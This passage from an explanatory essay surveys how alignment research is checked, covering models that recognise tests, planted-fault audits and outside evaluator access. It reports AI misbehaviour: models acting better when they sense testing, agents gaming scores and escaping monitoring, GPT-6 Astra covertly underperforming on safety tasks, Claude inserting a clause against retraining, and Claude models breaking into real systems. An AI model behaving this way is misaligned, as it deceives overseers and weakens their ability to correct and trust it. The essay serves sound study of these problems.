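A newer difficulty is that models can recognise a test and may behave better because of it, so a good result may not show how they behave otherwise. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misbehaviour on one set of tests, but about 8 per cent when researchers altered its activations to make it less aware of being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes indicated that it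 took a situation for a test when its written answer gave no sign of this.

In one kind of outside test, researchers plant a problem in a model and ask auditors to find it. The researchers know what they planted, so they can check the auditors' answers without relying on a judge's opinion of the model's ordinary behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI auditors did better on such a task with the team's tool than with the alternatives tested. However, a planted problem may be easier to find than a natural one.

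In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security testing. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August. The models' usual safeguards against hacking had been deliberately turned off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and willingness to do harm in order to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier reports on its models, so its tests had pointed to the right weaknesses, but its training had not removed them.

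When researchers retested 12 published defences against hostile inputs in 2025, all 12 failed.

### Who checks the results

Outsiders can repeat much of the work on emergent misalignment because the training examples and some of the models are public. They have less control over private models. Schreiber and Goldstein could not save copies of GPT-4o partway through training, so they could not test early stopping on it. They trained it at a much lower learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

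*Teaching Claude Why* is much harder to repeat because it depends on the private base model behind Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's own training data and its own audits. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that other companies may get different results, and call for replication across laboratories. Companies also retire models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Sonnet in 2025, so outsiders can no longer even query the model used in its best-known study of sparse autoencoders.

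A benchmark exercise like the one on the ammonia store could test whether the advice method works without Anthropic's data and staff. Several companies would try to fix the same fault in the same open model, each with its own methods, and an outside evaluator would test the results in situations that none of the companies had seen.

Evaluators have been getting more access to private systems. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors. It can redact confidential material or ask them to delay publication.

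METR used such access for *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which reported several ways for an AI agent to escape the company's monitoring. It also found that some training runs had no monitoring when the tests began, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. But this kind of access lets a few people check a company's work without letting the rest of the field repeat it.

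### AI systems that do alignment research

Companies increasingly use AI to run alignment experiments. Chen and colleagues had teams of Claude agents look for ways to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and saw its score. The agents tried 1,601 methods.

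The score measured how much of the gap to perfect performance a method closed. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, has closed half the gap. The researchers combined the shares from several test sets with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closes 50 per cent of the gap on one test set and 2 per cent on another scores 10 per cent, whereas an ordinary average would give 26.

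For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test set that the agents had never seen. Agents that worked on only one test set did not find methods that carried over to unseen tests. Kutasov and colleagues found something similar about training on cases like the test, although both studies come from Anthropic.

The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults for which the humans proposed ideas. But the humans could not see their scores and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score was typically off by 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison.

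Their check for side effects was also weak. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but a drop in the instruction-following score counted only if it exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. All the chosen methods passed, yet the score fell for all ten faults, in five cases by 9.5 to 12 points. It is hard to attribute all ten drops to chance, though any one of them could be noise.

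In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, and the released version scored 72 per cent. That is impressive for about 60 hours' work, but Sonnet 5 had been improving the model's score on that same audit, so the audit was no longer an independent check.

In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the study, Anthropic concedes that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging", while common failures are easier to count. By November the paper's title had dropped "reliably" and limited the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

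An AI agent doing research may also do it badly. The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had only rerun the same training to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became a reported result.

*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks presented as safety research than on matched tasks presented as work on making AI more capable. The model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items on the safety tasks and 16 per cent on the others, without disclosing that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown almost no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about tasks such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. Its monitors mostly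 missed the underperformance, and it has not found the exact cause.

This could make negative results especially unreliable, because a good method will look useless if the AI system testing it does a poor job. In a possible example from *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform* (2026), Lundqvist asked Claude Opus 5.5 to write training documents that would make a model accept retraining even in extreme cases, but Claude added a clause allowing a model to refuse changes it found abhorrent. The experiment then failed, although the same technique had worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and Claude may only have copied a common phrase. But anyone who had not read the documents closely might have concluded that the technique didn't work.

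### The five questions

Alignment training has had some outside tests, mainly from planted faults and real incidents, but most scores that researchers use to choose between methods still depend on an AI judge.

Independent teams agree that narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour in large models, but they disagree about how often this happens and why. They have not yet reached similar agreement about the findings of *Teaching Claude Why*, whose main experiments come from one company.

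Later work depends on both results, but one is safer to rely on than the other. Anyone who trains a misaligned model for an audit will soon see whether the training worked. Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every released model since Opus 4.5, and a failure of those methods could go unnoticed for much longer if the models recognise the tests.

Evidence has changed practice. Anthropic trained two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in its test, but did not use that data for later models. Its researchers now advise against relying on such training to fix broad faults. As with sparse autoencoders, no law or regulator required them to keep the old method.

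The same freedom makes it easy to adopt a method too early. A company can make a training method standard for its models as soon as its own tests look good, and millions of people may be using those models before anyone outside the company has repeated the experiment.
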